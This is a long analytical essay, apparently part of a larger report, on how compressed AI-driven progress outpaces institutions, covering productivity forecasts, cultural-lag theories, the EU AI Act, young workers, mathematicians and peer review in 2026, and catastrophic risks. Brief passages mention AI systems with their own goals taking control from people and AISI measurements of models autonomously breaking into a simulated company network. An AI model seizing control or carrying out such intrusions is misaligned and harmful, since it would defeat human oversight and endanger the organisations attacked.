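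### Productivity estimates

Economists' forecasts of AI's effect on productivity differ by a factor of about twenty. Acharya, Shao and Xu (2026), in *AI and Productivity*, put the estimate by Daron Acemoglu of MIT at 0.064 percentage points a year. Acemoglu multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI will affect by the average cost saving on those tasks. He assumes that AI could help with about a fifth of tasks and that using it will be worthwhile for a little under a quarter of those within ten years. That leaves about 4.6 per cent of all tasks. With an average cost saving of about 14 per cent, the total gain is

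0.046 × 0.14 ≈ 0.0064

or 0.64 per cent over ten years.

Because the formula multiplies its inputs, moderately more favourable assumptions give a far larger result. Suppose AI could help with half of all tasks, using it was worthwhile for 60 per cent of those, and the average saving was 40 per cent. The gain would be 12 per cent over ten years, or about 1.1 points a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same kind of formula with a range of assumptions and got results from 0.07 to 1.24 points a year. They also tried a different method, assuming that AI will raise growth as much as earlier technologies such as electricity and computing did.

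| Estimate | Points added to yearly productivity growth | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.064 | Cheaper performance of existing tasks |
| Aghion and Bunel, by task | 0.07 to 1.24 | The same, with a range of assumptions |
| Aghion and Bunel, by history | 0.8 to 1.3 | A boost like those from earlier general-purpose technologies |
| Bontadini and colleagues | Up to 1 in the United States | Effects on production and on innovation |

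Acemoglu's figure is for total factor productivity, while Bontadini and colleagues estimate output per hour, which also rises when workers get more software and equipment. But the main difference is that Acemoglu leaves out most of the gains from new products and faster research, which are central to Bontadini and colleagues' framework. He also bases his estimate on the abilities of early generative AI, so it would be too low if later systems can do many more tasks at a worthwhile cost.

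Bontadini and colleagues argue that the effect is already visible in official statistics. Growth in output per hour in American businesses outside farming averaged 2 per cent a year from 2017 to 2024, 1.2 points faster than from 2012 to 2017. Software products and software research contributed half of the growth and half of the acceleration. This is good evidence that software matters a great deal to productivity, but much of that software wasn't AI, and ChatGPT appeared only towards the end of the period.

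Acharya and colleagues studied how adopting AI affected innovation at 2,600 listed American companies between 2011 and 2021. Adopters had about 14 per cent more patents in the following year than they would otherwise have had, and 19 per cent more in the third year. The researchers estimate that productivity rose by 8.9 per cent among adopters and fell by 0.7 per cent among the other companies. They calculate that this raised combined productivity by 0.61 per cent, so large gains at some companies can make only a small difference overall.

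The AI in that study consisted mainly of machine-learning tools that predate today's chatbots. It is also hard to tell how much of the gain AI caused. One version of the analysis, designed to separate cause from coincidence, implies that AI multiplies patents about 450-fold, which isn't credible. The study supports the idea that AI can help companies innovate, but it is much weaker evidence of how large the effect will be.

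None of the forecasts in the table describes an economy in which AI can replace most workers. An extra 1.3 percentage points of growth a year for a decade would raise output per hour by about 14 per cent, whereas a century of ordinary progress would multiply productivity about 3.5 times. The economists' forecasts may be right for AI as a tool but a poor guide to the effects of systems that can do almost any job.

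### Ordinary work and research

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (Epoch AI, 2025) that people who expect AI to transform the economy pay too much attention to science. Research is a small part of the economy, and growth also comes from giving workers more equipment and from using existing knowledge more widely. AI could therefore create most of its value by doing ordinary work in offices, shops, warehouses and factories.

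The United States spends about 3.5 per cent of its national income on research and development, so AI that made all of it free would directly save that much. Wages make up somewhat less than 60 per cent of national income, so AI that did a tenth of all paid work for free would save nearly 6 per cent.

Erdil and Barnett also doubt that AI will automate research first. Besides thinking hard about problems, researchers handle equipment, coordinate with colleagues and keep long projects on course. AI that could do all of this could also do a large part of most other jobs, so Erdil and Barnett expect it to change the wider economy before it fully automates research. They still think AI could drive growth, because AI workers could produce the income to pay for more computers and robots, which would do the work of still more workers.

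The direct saving understates the value of research, because other companies and later generations also benefit from discoveries. If AI doubled productivity growth from 1.25 to 2.5 per cent a year, output after ten years would be 13 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been, more than twice the gain from automating a tenth of ordinary work. But this assumes that discoveries reach users at once. If each took 15 years to reach them, faster research would add nothing in the first decade. By contrast, a company can use AI for its accounts as soon as it has a reliable product and has reorganised the office.

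## How societies adjust, and why many changes at once are harder

Adaptation lag is the time it takes laws, institutions, skills and habits to adjust to a new technology, which people may already be using every day. Electric motors spread slowly, so people had decades to adjust as they went, but a chatbot that reaches hundreds of millions of users within three years leaves far less time. The main theories of why adjustment takes so long are older than today's AI, and each explains a different part of the delay.

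### Ogburn's cultural lag

The American sociologist William Ogburn introduced the idea of cultural lag in *Social Change* (1922). He distinguished material culture, such as machines and buildings, from the customs, laws and beliefs that people develop to live with it. The two depend on each other, so problems arise when one changes long before the other.

His best-known example was industrial accidents. By about 1870, machines in American factories were injuring large numbers of workers. A worker who sued had to prove that the employer was at fault, and usually lost if a fellow worker had caused the accident. These rules made some sense in a small workshop with simple tools. States didn't begin to pass lasting laws that compensated workers regardless of fault until around 1910, a lag of about forty years.

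Ogburn later added that lags pile up when inventions come quickly. On average, the number of changes that a society is still adjusting to is

changes per year × lag in years

If a major change comes every ten years and a society takes forty years to adjust to each one, it is adjusting to four changes at any time. If a major change came every year and adjustment still took forty years, it would be adjusting to forty at once. To get back to four, it would have to adjust to each change in four years.

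Sociologists have objected that nobody can measure a lag without first deciding what a good adjustment would be. A factory owner in 1890 may have thought the old accident law worked well. Laws can also change before technology does, although the theory can give the impression that technology always moves first. In 1970 the US Congress ordered carmakers to cut their cars' main pollutants by about 90 per cent, and catalytic converters became common a few years later because of that law. Ogburn accepted that customs or laws could change first, but thought that in modern societies technology usually did.

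### Toffler's future shock

In *Future Shock* (1970), the American writer Alvin Toffler was more concerned with individuals. He used the title phrase to mean the stress and disorientation people feel when they go through too much change too quickly. He expected people to change jobs, homes and friends ever more often, and warned of a mass breakdown if the pace kept rising.

Toffler relied partly on research by the psychiatrists Thomas Holmes and Richard Rahe, who assigned points to life events: 100 for the death of a spouse, 50 for marriage, 20 for moving house. Rahe and his colleagues scored more than 2,500 American sailors this way and found that those with more points became ill more often on their next voyage. But the correlation was only about 0.12, so life changes accounted for little more than 1 per cent of the variation in illness. The scale also mostly measures bereavement, divorce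 and money trouble, which can happen even when technology doesn't change.

Toffler's prediction of mass breakdown is hard to reconcile with later experience, since billions of people took up mobile phones and the internet without one. His claim that people can only deal with so much novelty at once is more plausible. A nurse can learn a new records system in a few weeks, but may struggle if the hospital also replaces its pumps and treatment guidelines in the same month.

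### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma for regulators in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they know too little about its effects to say what to change. By the time they know, companies have built factories around it and customers depend on it, so changing it is slow and expensive.

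Leaded petrol fits this description quite well. American companies began selling it in 1923, and over the next fifty years carmakers and refiners around the world designed engines and fuels that relied on it. The United States didn't end its sale for road vehicles until 1996, and Algeria, the last country to do so, stopped in 2021. Ignorance explains only part of the delay, because workers making the additive had died of lead poisoning as early as 1924 and doctors had warned about the exhaust.

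Societies can also replace entrenched technologies sooner than the dilemma suggests. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs, the gases in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed to cut production in 1987, and rich countries had almost stopped production by 1996. The switch was easier because a few companies made most of the CFCs and could sell substitutes.

Faster change makes the dilemma worse when harm takes a fixed time to appear. Suppose a new product damages people's health after five years of use. If the product takes fifteen years to become entrenched, regulators have ten years after the harm appears when they can still act easily. If it becomes entrenched in two years, they learn of the harm three years after that. Harms that grow with the number of users, such as fraud, are different because they appear sooner when a product spreads quickly.

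### Marchant's pacing problem

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, described what he calls the pacing problem in a 2011 book he edited with Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert. Legislators wrote many laws as if technology would stay roughly the same, and Marchant argues that legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower at updating those laws.

For example, an American privacy law from 1986 let investigators read emails more than 180 days old without a search warrant. Storage was expensive then, so a message left on a server for six months looked abandoned. Once people began keeping years of mail online, the same rule exposed most of their private correspondence. In 2010, 24 years after the law passed, an appeals court ruled that investigators needed a warrant.

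Some people think the law doesn't have to keep up with each new technology. Fraud is illegal whether the swindler uses a letter or a chatbot, and courts can apply negligence law to machines that nobody had imagined when judges developed that law. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst who favours light regulation, also sees benefits when the law lags behind technology, because inventors can try things before officials can forbid them. Both points are fair, but they work best for harms that resemble old ones and can be repaired afterwards.

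### Ten times the change for the same people

MacAskill and Moorhouse, who forecast a century of progress in a decade, ask readers to imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in the ten years after 1925. Astronauts reach the moon in 1929. The Manhattan Project produces an atomic bomb three months after it begins. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide what to do. After the real crisis, his brother Robert wrote that he believed they would have taken a much riskier course if they'd had to decide within 24 hours.

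If everything sped up equally, including thought and conversation, history would run faster but end up in the same place. Problems arise when some things speed up more than others. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore suggest another version of the thought experiment, in which technology changes as much as it did between 1925 and 2025, but everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day, about a tenth of the usual time. People would have far less time to understand each development and would be under more pressure to act.

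Faster research wouldn't let ships cross the Atlantic in a tenth of the time, so an event like the Cuban missile crisis could still last thirteen days rather than 31 hours. But leaders would have to deal with ten times as many new developments in the same number of days.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also point out that institutions have rigid schedules. If progress were ten times faster than usual, a parliament elected for four years would see as much technological change as normally happens in forty. A surgeon who trained for ten years would start work with an education a century out of date by today's standards. Learning from mistakes over a human lifetime, as people usually do, would be much too slow.

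The comparison exaggerates the pressure if new inventions take a long time to reach everyday use, because people only have to adjust to a technology once it is deployed. It also leaves out help from AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse think very capable AI advisers could greatly improve decisions, but people would still have to read the advice, argue about it and agree.

### A backlog of decisions

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a legislature can settle 5 issues raised by new technology each year. If 4 new ones arise each year, it keeps up. If 12 arise, it falls 7 further behind every year. Doubling its capacity to 10 would slow that to 2 a year, but the backlog would still grow.

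| New issues a year | Settled a year | Backlog after 10 years | Time to clear the backlog if new issues stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | none | none |
| 12 | 5 | 70 | 14 years |
| 12 | 10 | 20 | 2 years |

In practice, delays would grow even before new issues outnumbered those the legislature could settle. Issues don't arrive evenly, and some take longer than others. If both vary at random, a standard formula from the theory of queues gives the average time from the moment an issue arises until the legislature settles it:

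1 / (issues settled per year − new issues per year)

If a legislature can settle 5 issues a year and 4 arise, it settles each one an average of one year after it arises. That average rises to two years when 4.5 issues arise annually and ten years when 4.9 do. A small increase in new issues can therefore cause long delays at an institution that seems to be coping.

Real legislatures can put the most important issues first, ignore trivial ones, and settle several with one general law. Some issues also disappear when a product fails. A legislature that chose its priorities well might avoid most of the harm by dealing with only 5 issues out of 12. But it would have to recognise the important ones early, which Collingridge thought people couldn't do.

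### Why breadth makes adjustment harder

If rocketry alone sped up, most of the work of adjusting would fall to a few specialists. In the United States, an office of the Federal Aviation Administration licenses commercial launches. Congress could give that office more engineers and let it update its own rules. Judges, teachers and most voters would hardly notice.

When many fields speed up together, specialised regulators can still do much of the work in parallel. A drug regulator can assess new drugs while an aviation regulator certifies new aircraft. But neither can rewrite liability law, retrain displaced workers or decide how much surveillance a democracy should allow. Those decisions go to the same few institutions whichever field they come from. The US Supreme Court hears arguments in only about 60 cases a year, and Congress passed fewer than 300 laws in the two years from 2023 to 2024.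 News coverage and voters' time are limited too. Agencies may also compete for staff who understand AI, since they would all need them at once.

The changes also affect one another. AI that diagnoses illness raises questions about who pays for a mistake, who may see medical records and what doctors should learn. Four issues form 6 possible pairs, and 12 issues form 66. Most pairs won't need a joint decision, but if one in ten does, a legislature with 12 issues has six or seven extra problems that no single committee is responsible for.

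Simultaneous changes also make it harder to learn from experience. Flying became safe largely because investigators studied each crash and regulators changed the rules, while most aircraft stayed similar enough for the lessons to still apply. If the aircraft, the air traffic system and the pilots' training all changed every year, investigators would struggle to work out which change had caused a crash, and their answer might be out of date by the time they had it.

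Faster progress can also bring better tools for adjusting, such as AI that drafts rules or finds contradictions in existing ones. To keep up, those tools would have to speed up decisions about as much as research increases the number of new problems, and a legislature might be the last institution to adopt them.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is a recent example of how lawmaking lags. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it became law in August 2024. Bans on a few practices applied from February 2025, and duties for makers of general-purpose models applied from August 2025. Companies with "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, had to comply from August 2026, or from August 2027 if the AI was part of a regulated product such as a medical device.

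In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, partly because the technical standards companies needed weren't ready. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the amending law had taken effect on 27 July, six days before the first of those duties would have applied. The main duties for high-risk systems will now start on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, more than six and a half years after the original proposal. If the length of task that AI can complete doubled every seven months over that time, it would grow about 2,000-fold.

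The Commission had also based its proposal on how AI is used, with stricter rules for hiring or credit scoring than for video games. That approach doesn't suit a model that can do all of these things, and the proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out nineteen months after the proposal, and legislators had to work out most of those rules during the negotiations. This is close to Collingridge's dilemma, because the EU started too early to know what it would need to regulate.

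Older laws on privacy, discrimination and product safety applied all along, so there was never a complete gap in the law. Governments can also move faster. The law that postponed the duties took eight months from proposal to effect. China published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023 and had final ones in force by August, less than nine months after ChatGPT's release. Chinese regulators didn't need 27 governments and an elected parliament to agree, as the EU does, but that process also gives people a say in the laws that affect them.

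### Wages in industrial Britain

In early industrial Britain, many workers waited most of their lives for better pay. The economic historian Robert Allen (2009) calls the period "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845. Allen compared output per worker with real wages, which are wages adjusted for prices:

| Period | Rise in output per worker | Rise in real wages |
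|---|---|---|
| 1780 to 1840 | 46 per cent | 12 per cent |
| 1840 to 1900 | 90 per cent | 123 per cent |

If wages had kept pace with output, they would have been about 30 per cent higher by 1840. Most of the gains went to the owners of capital. The earnings of handloom weavers, who competed directly with machines, fell by more than half. Wages in general did not begin to catch up until around 1840, when someone who had started weaving at 15 in 1800 would have been 55.

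Allen attributes the pause mostly to investment. The new methods needed a lot of machinery and buildings, and profits had to rise before owners had saved enough to pay for them. Once owners had made these investments, workers became more productive and better paid. If he is right, the pause is good evidence that gains can take generations to reach workers, but weaker evidence that slow laws or habits caused the delay. Other historians also dispute the figures. Gregory Clark estimates that wages rose sooner and by more.

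Displaced workers can adjust more easily when only one occupation shrinks. If an occupation with 2 per cent of all jobs loses half of them, employment in the rest of the economy has to grow by about 1 per cent to absorb everyone. If AI halved employment in occupations with 40 per cent of all jobs, the remaining occupations would have to grow by a third. Workers would also have fewer safe occupations to retrain for.

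### Young workers today

Nothing on that scale has happened so far. The Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in August 2026 that they saw no widespread displacement of workers by AI. But among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. Their first paper on the subject, a year earlier, reported a relative fall of 13 per cent.

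The pattern is plausible, because beginners often do simple, well-described tasks that AI handles well, while older colleagues rely more on experience. But the cause is still uncertain. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, and technology companies had hired unusually many people during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors compared workers within the same companies to remove some of these effects, but a company may cut its junior programmers and keep its junior accountants for reasons unrelated to AI. Governments that want to help young workers have to act before economists agree on the cause.

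Education lengthens the delay. A student who chose a four-year computing degree in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out, graduated in 2026, when AI was writing most of the new code at some companies.

### Mathematicians in autumn 2026

Mathematics is currently the clearest case of a whole profession trying to adjust to AI, because AI has advanced so quickly there. In June 2026, mathematicians published the Leiden Declaration, which states the principles they wanted to protect as the field took up AI. They drew it up in less than a year, according to Collas (2026). Columbia News' *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* reports that more than 2,100 mathematicians signed it and that the International Mathematical Union endorsed it. Mathematicians had started early and moved quickly for a worldwide profession, but OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof only about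 three months after the declaration was published.

Three days after that announcement, on 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published a statement on the "severe misalignment" between AI companies' goals and their own. They wrote that solving problems is only a means to understanding, which comes from processes that "invariably take time and are based on human interaction" (The Straits Times, *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*). By October, 28 medallists and more than 8,000 other researchers supported the statement, according to Mint.

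Mathematicians' opinions of AI changed within months. Howlett notes in *25 winners of math's ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline* that Terence Tao, one of the signatories, had been publicly optimistic about AI for years and had recently appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI. In September, Tao wrote that the situation had deteriorated markedly. Other leading mathematicians launched an Association for Human Mathematics in the same week.

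The disagreement is partly about whether mathematics is being harmed or just changing. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, expects the medallists' objections to become less convincing over time. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he argues that ideas of understanding and proof have always evolved. His example is the classification of finite simple groups, which already runs to thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. His employer sells AI, but the example is a good one. The difference in pace still matters, because people produced that classification over decades and had time to explain it to one another, whereas OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in a day.

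Some of the conflict is about control. Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’* (2026) reported on 17 September that mathematicians had asked the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, to declare an AI emergency. More than 300 people attended a meeting there on 29 October, and over 750 others joined online. Ben Green of Oxford opened it by describing a possible golden age in which much of what mathematicians value is under threat, according to Plus Maths' *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?*.

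Infobae's *Matemáticos temen que OpenAI y Anthropic controlen quién accede a los hallazgos* (2026) reports that mathematicians fear the two companies will decide who may use the strongest models and will keep results behind paywalls. OpenAI and Anthropic have each promised $5 million to a fund that gives some researchers access. But Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London pointed out that no institution in Romania, her home country, can apply, and she thinks most countries are in the same position. The meeting Infobae covered ended without a joint statement or a date for talks with the companies. A Royal Society report published on 16 November refers to questions about how research is "carried out, understood and shared", as quoted in Number 10's *The Royal Society recognizes the knowledge production problem* (2026).

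Careers may be the hardest thing to adjust. Universities have judged mathematicians largely by the problems they solve, and Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος reports that younger researchers are the most worried. A doctoral student who has spent three years on a problem can see AI solve it overnight, and still needs publications to get a job. *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees* (Harlev, 2026), written by a doctoral student, asks universities to name the activities they still value in this year's job advertisements, without waiting for the whole profession to agree. Hiring happens every year, so committees could do this much sooner than anyone could reform doctoral training.

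### Too many papers for the reviewers

Peer review, in which other experts check a paper before a journal or conference accepts it, is a real example of a backlog. Most mathematicians first post their papers on arXiv, an online archive that volunteers moderate. It received 4,040 mathematics papers in January 2026 and 6,307 in August, a rise of 56 per cent. In *Where will all the papers go?*, Craven (2026) says journals can't absorb such an increase, and reckons that with AI he could produce and carefully read two minor but useful papers a day. If every paper went to a journal and journals could handle only 4,040 a month, August alone would add more than 2,200 papers to the queue.

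The number of reviewers hasn't grown to match. Craven, a mathematician at Birmingham, expects editors to avoid reviewers who mainly publish AI-generated papers, so more of the work will fall on the remaining experts. Reviewers are usually unpaid and do the work because others review their papers in return, but an AI system that produces papers doesn't review any.

Other fields have the same problem. Monthly submissions to arXiv across all subjects took eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024. They then doubled again in two years, to 40,363. According to Hiemstra (2026), the ICLR machine learning conference received about 60,000 submissions for its 2027 meeting. Hiemstra shared a post describing this as more than in all earlier years combined. If each paper gets three reviews and each review takes four hours, reviewing them all would take about 720,000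 hours, or a year's work for some 400 people.

Some responses came quickly. From 1 October, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the limit a stopgap while the archive improves its procedures. The limit applies to the person who submits a paper and not to every author, so large teams can take turns submitting (telescoper, 2026).

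Authors have begun to check their own work with AI too. Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), by Tim Gehrunger of ETH Zurich, compares papers from before August 2026 with those from August and September. The share with a major error, one that required reworking a central claim, fell from 5.95 per cent of 656 papers to 1.46 per cent of 137. The later figure is only two papers, so the true rate could be much higher, and the two groups may have contained different kinds of paper. But if the figures are typical, the number of seriously flawed mathematics papers fell even as the total rose.

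AI could also review papers for journals. The political scientist Gary King and the data scientist Steven Worthington found AI reviews better than human ones on nearly every measure, and far cheaper. Musgrave, in *The Machine Starts*, thinks King and Worthington claim more than they show. He also describes a fear that the instructions given to an AI reviewer would fix in place whatever standards dominated a field at the time. Journals would then have adjusted quickly, but in a way that later researchers might find hard to undo.

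### Covid-19 and fast adjustment

The Covid-19 pandemic is the best evidence that institutions can adjust much faster than usual. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised a fully tested vaccine on 2 December. The previous record was about four years, for the mumps vaccine. Regulators examined results as they came in instead of waiting for a complete file, and companies overlapped stages of testing. The US Congress also moved quickly, passing a relief law worth about $2.2 trillion two weeks after the president declared a national emergency.

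So the usual timetable is partly a choice, and governments can shorten it when delay would mean thousands of deaths a day. They also had a head start, because scientists had worked on mRNA vaccines for decades and American law already let regulators authorise products in an emergency. Nearly everyone agreed that there was an emergency and that a vaccine would help. People agree less about what AI will do to jobs or to mathematics.

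The speed also depended on concentrating on one problem. Hospitals postponed operations, and the waiting list for planned treatment in England grew from about 4.6 million people in early 2020 to more than 7 million in late 2022. In England and Wales, the backlog in the Crown Court, which tries serious crimes, grew from about 38,000 cases to about 60,000 by mid-2021. Infection and lockdowns caused much of this directly, so the figures don't isolate the effect of officials turning their attention elsewhere. But a government can't respond to ten emergencies at once by putting everything else aside for each of them.

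## What is at stake when progress is compressed

Slower progress would give institutions more time to adjust, but it would delay the benefits, and some people would die waiting for them. Amodei hopes that today's children will grow up to think of disease in general the way people now think of scurvy and smallpox. He points out that hundreds of millions of people also live with conditions such as depression, addiction and schizophrenia, and he expects neuroscience to speed up about as much as the rest of biology. The average cancer drug adds only a few months of life, so there is a lot of room for improvement. Doctors also generally use drugs once regulators have approved them, so new drugs tend to reach patients.

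Goods and energy could become much cheaper too. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a century of technological progress to more than double average incomes, and robots that can do most physical work to raise them again. They give solar panels as an example of how mass production lowers prices. The price per watt has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976, while installed capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold, or by about 17 doublings, so the price has halved with roughly every 2.2 doublings. At that rate, it would halve in six and a half years if capacity doubled every three years, and in a little over two if robots built the factories and capacity doubled every year. But the other costs of electricity, such as land and cables, may not fall as quickly.

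### The cost of a ten-year delay

The number of deaths that an earlier treatment prevents is

yearly deaths × share of deaths the treatment prevents × years gained

Suppose a disease kills 600,000 people a year and a new treatment prevents half of those deaths. If the treatment arrives ten years sooner, it prevents 3 million deaths, or 25,000 for each month gained. Slow adoption doesn't change this total if it is equally slow whenever the treatment arrives, because every hospital still starts using it ten years earlier. The total is smaller if patients would have had another treatment in the meantime. For example, if an older drug would have prevented a fifth of the deaths, the new one would prevent only another 1.8 million.

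The same arithmetic shows roughly how much risk would cancel out the gain. Suppose rushing AI development brings this treatment forward by ten years but also makes a catastrophe that kills a billion people more likely. If the added risk is 0.3 percentage points, the added expected deaths equal the deaths prevented by the earlier treatment. If AI brings forward equally good treatments for ten such diseases, the break-even risk rises to 3 percentage points. A general AI system can therefore justify more risk than a narrow technology that helps with one disease. People who care a lot about future generations would accept much less risk of human extinction than this, because extinction would also prevent all later lives.

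Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, point out that the best pace depends on what someone values. A person who cares most about their own or their family's survival may want superintelligence soon enough to benefit from the medicine it makes possible. Someone who cares little about the distant future might prefer to postpone it until they are close to death, since its arrival could be dangerous and by then they would have little life left to lose.

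### How speed itself creates danger

Some technologies are dangerous at any pace, but fast progress can make them harder to manage. One reason is that a harmful use may arrive before the defence against it. Suppose researchers discover five new means of attack in a century, one every 20 years. They find a defence two years after each discovery, and governments take another five years to install it everywhere. Society is then exposed to each threat for seven years.

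If research becomes ten times as fast and installation doesn't, each gap shrinks to 5.2 years, but a new threat arrives every two years. The later gaps grow much longer if the same engineers and officials have to install every defence and can only work on one at a time:

| | Ordinary pace | Fast research, defences installed in parallel | Fast research, defences installed one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
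| Average gap before a defence is in place | 7 years | 5.2 years | 11.2 years |
| Total exposure to all five threats | 35 years | 26 years | 56 years |
| Most threats without a defence at once | 1 | 3 | 4 |

In this example, faster research reduces total exposure if defenders can work in parallel, though it concentrates the danger in a much shorter period. Consistent with this, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the yearly risk of a global catastrophe to be significantly higher for many years, but they don't claim that fast progress is worse overall than slow progress. Risk also depends on the order of events, because richer societies tend to spend more on safety. It would be lower if people gained much of the new wealth before the most dangerous technologies arrived.

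Faster growth also makes a lead more valuable. Suppose one country is a year ahead of another and their industries grow at the same rate. At 3 per cent growth a year, the leader's industry is 3 per cent larger. If industry doubles every year, the leader's is twice as large, and if it doubles every three months, the leader's is 16 times as large. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a leader could use this temporary advantage to secure minerals, chips and sites for power stations before its rivals realised how important they were. The advantage would be smaller if rivals could quickly copy or buy the technology.

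The value of a lead gives everyone a reason to take risks. Bostrom and his co-authors expect developers racing to be first to spend less on safety research and be less willing to wait for tests. A country that fears it will soon fall behind permanently may even start a war while it still has a chance of winning.

Haste does the most damage when people can't correct their mistakes. If a parliament passes a bad law in a hurry and amends it five years later, most of the harm may last only five years. A decision about who owns the resources of another planet could be much harder to undo.

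### The grand challenges

MacAskill and Moorhouse call a development a "grand challenge" if how people handle it would significantly affect the value of present and future life. One such challenge is that AI systems with goals of their own might take control from people. MacAskill and Moorhouse mostly leave that one to other writers, and argue that people would face many other challenges even if AI systems did what their owners wanted.

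New destructive technologies are the most familiar of these. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that one deadly, insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit in a single large aircraft hangar, so a government could build such a force quickly and in secret. They also expect AI to reduce the expertise and money needed to make biological weapons, while protection depends on stockpiling equipment beforehand. Even a defence can be dangerous if it arrives suddenly. A country with a reliable missile shield could launch a nuclear attack without fearing retaliation, so its rivals might attack before the shield was finished. If building the shield took decades, the rivals would have time to negotiate or to develop a way round it.

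AI could also concentrate power. Dictators now depend on soldiers, police and officials, who sometimes refuse orders or change sides. If AI systems and robots did those jobs and obeyed one person, people would lose that protection. A society that automated its army over fifty years could test safeguards and learn from other countries' mistakes, but one that did so in five might deploy the machines before agreeing whose orders they should refuse.

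Whoever held power could try to make their values permanent. Constitutions and scriptures have helped institutions last for centuries because people can copy the text exactly. AI officials could be copied exactly too, so a regime wouldn't have to win the loyalty of each new generation. Much of the world was under colonial rule in 1925, and most of it became independent over the next fifty years. If the governments of 1925 had made their values permanent, that change might never have happened. Compressed progress makes this kind of entrenchment more likely because the means to do it could arrive before people had time to reconsider their values.

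Nobody knows whether, or under what conditions, an AI system could have experiences that matter morally. Companies can copy software much faster than philosophers and scientists can settle the question, so there may be billions of these systems before anyone knows how to treat them. Commercial pressure could also distort the evidence, because some customers will want companions that seem to have feelings, while developers will have a reason to train other systems to deny having any. If AI systems can suffer, people who ignore this could cause suffering on an enormous scale. But if people gave every running copy a vote, whichever systems copied themselves fastest would gain most of the political power.

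Industry in space could eventually become far larger than industry on Earth, which receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare claiming resources in space to the expansion of Russia, which grew 50-fold in area between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly thanks to better weapons, and still benefits from that territory. If other star systems are easier to defend than to attack, the first settlers could keep them indefinitely. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025, the last significant international agreement on space was nearly 60 years old. At the ordinary pace of progress, governments would have generations to replace it before anyone could make such claims.

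These challenges depend on different advances. Large-scale industry in space would need robots that can build factories and more robots with little human help. Automating a bureaucracy needs less, because much of the work already happens on computers. Cyberattacks need only software, and AI is already changing them.

### Cybersecurity in 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how quickly AI is getting better at hacking. It gives models self-contained tasks and estimates how long a human expert would need for each. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, tracks the length of task that the best models complete 80 per cent of the time. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it estimated that the length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two newer models, Claude Mythos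 Preview and GPT-5.5, then did considerably better than either trend predicted.

Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, found a similar pace. Using 291 tasks, it estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Both estimates are uncertain. AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the best models completed nearly all of them. AISI also limited how much text each model could process per task, which kept the results comparable but understated what the models could do.

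Organisations have been slow to fix even the flaws they know about. The American telecoms company Verizon studied how more than 13,000 organisations handled critical flaws that attackers were known to have used. CyberScoop reports that the organisations fully fixed only 26 per cent of these flaws, down from 38 per cent a year earlier. The median time to fix one completely rose from 32 days to 43.

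The data run from November 2024 to October 2025, as CPO Magazine points out, so the models of 2026 didn't cause the decline. The cause was probably a growing workload. According to SecurityWeek, the median organisation had 50 per cent more of these flaws to fix than the year before. Fixing 26 per cent of that longer list is equivalent to fixing 39 per cent of the earlier one, which is close to the 38 per cent fixed the year before. Security teams seem to have been working at their limit already, although this calculation combines an overall share with a median.

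A doubling time of 4.7 months implies that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete grew almost sixfold over roughly the same year. AI's hacking ability was therefore improving quickly while defenders were getting slower. This doesn't show that defenders have already lost, because the two measures have different units and 43 days is much shorter than 4.7 months. AI also helps defenders, who told AISI that recent models had made them much better at finding flaws, but finding more flaws only helps an organisation if it can also fix them.

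AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger security than its earlier tests and no deliberately planted way in. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. But in late 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, typically in about 15 hours and for $168. GPT-6 Astra also solved it in every run it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never did.

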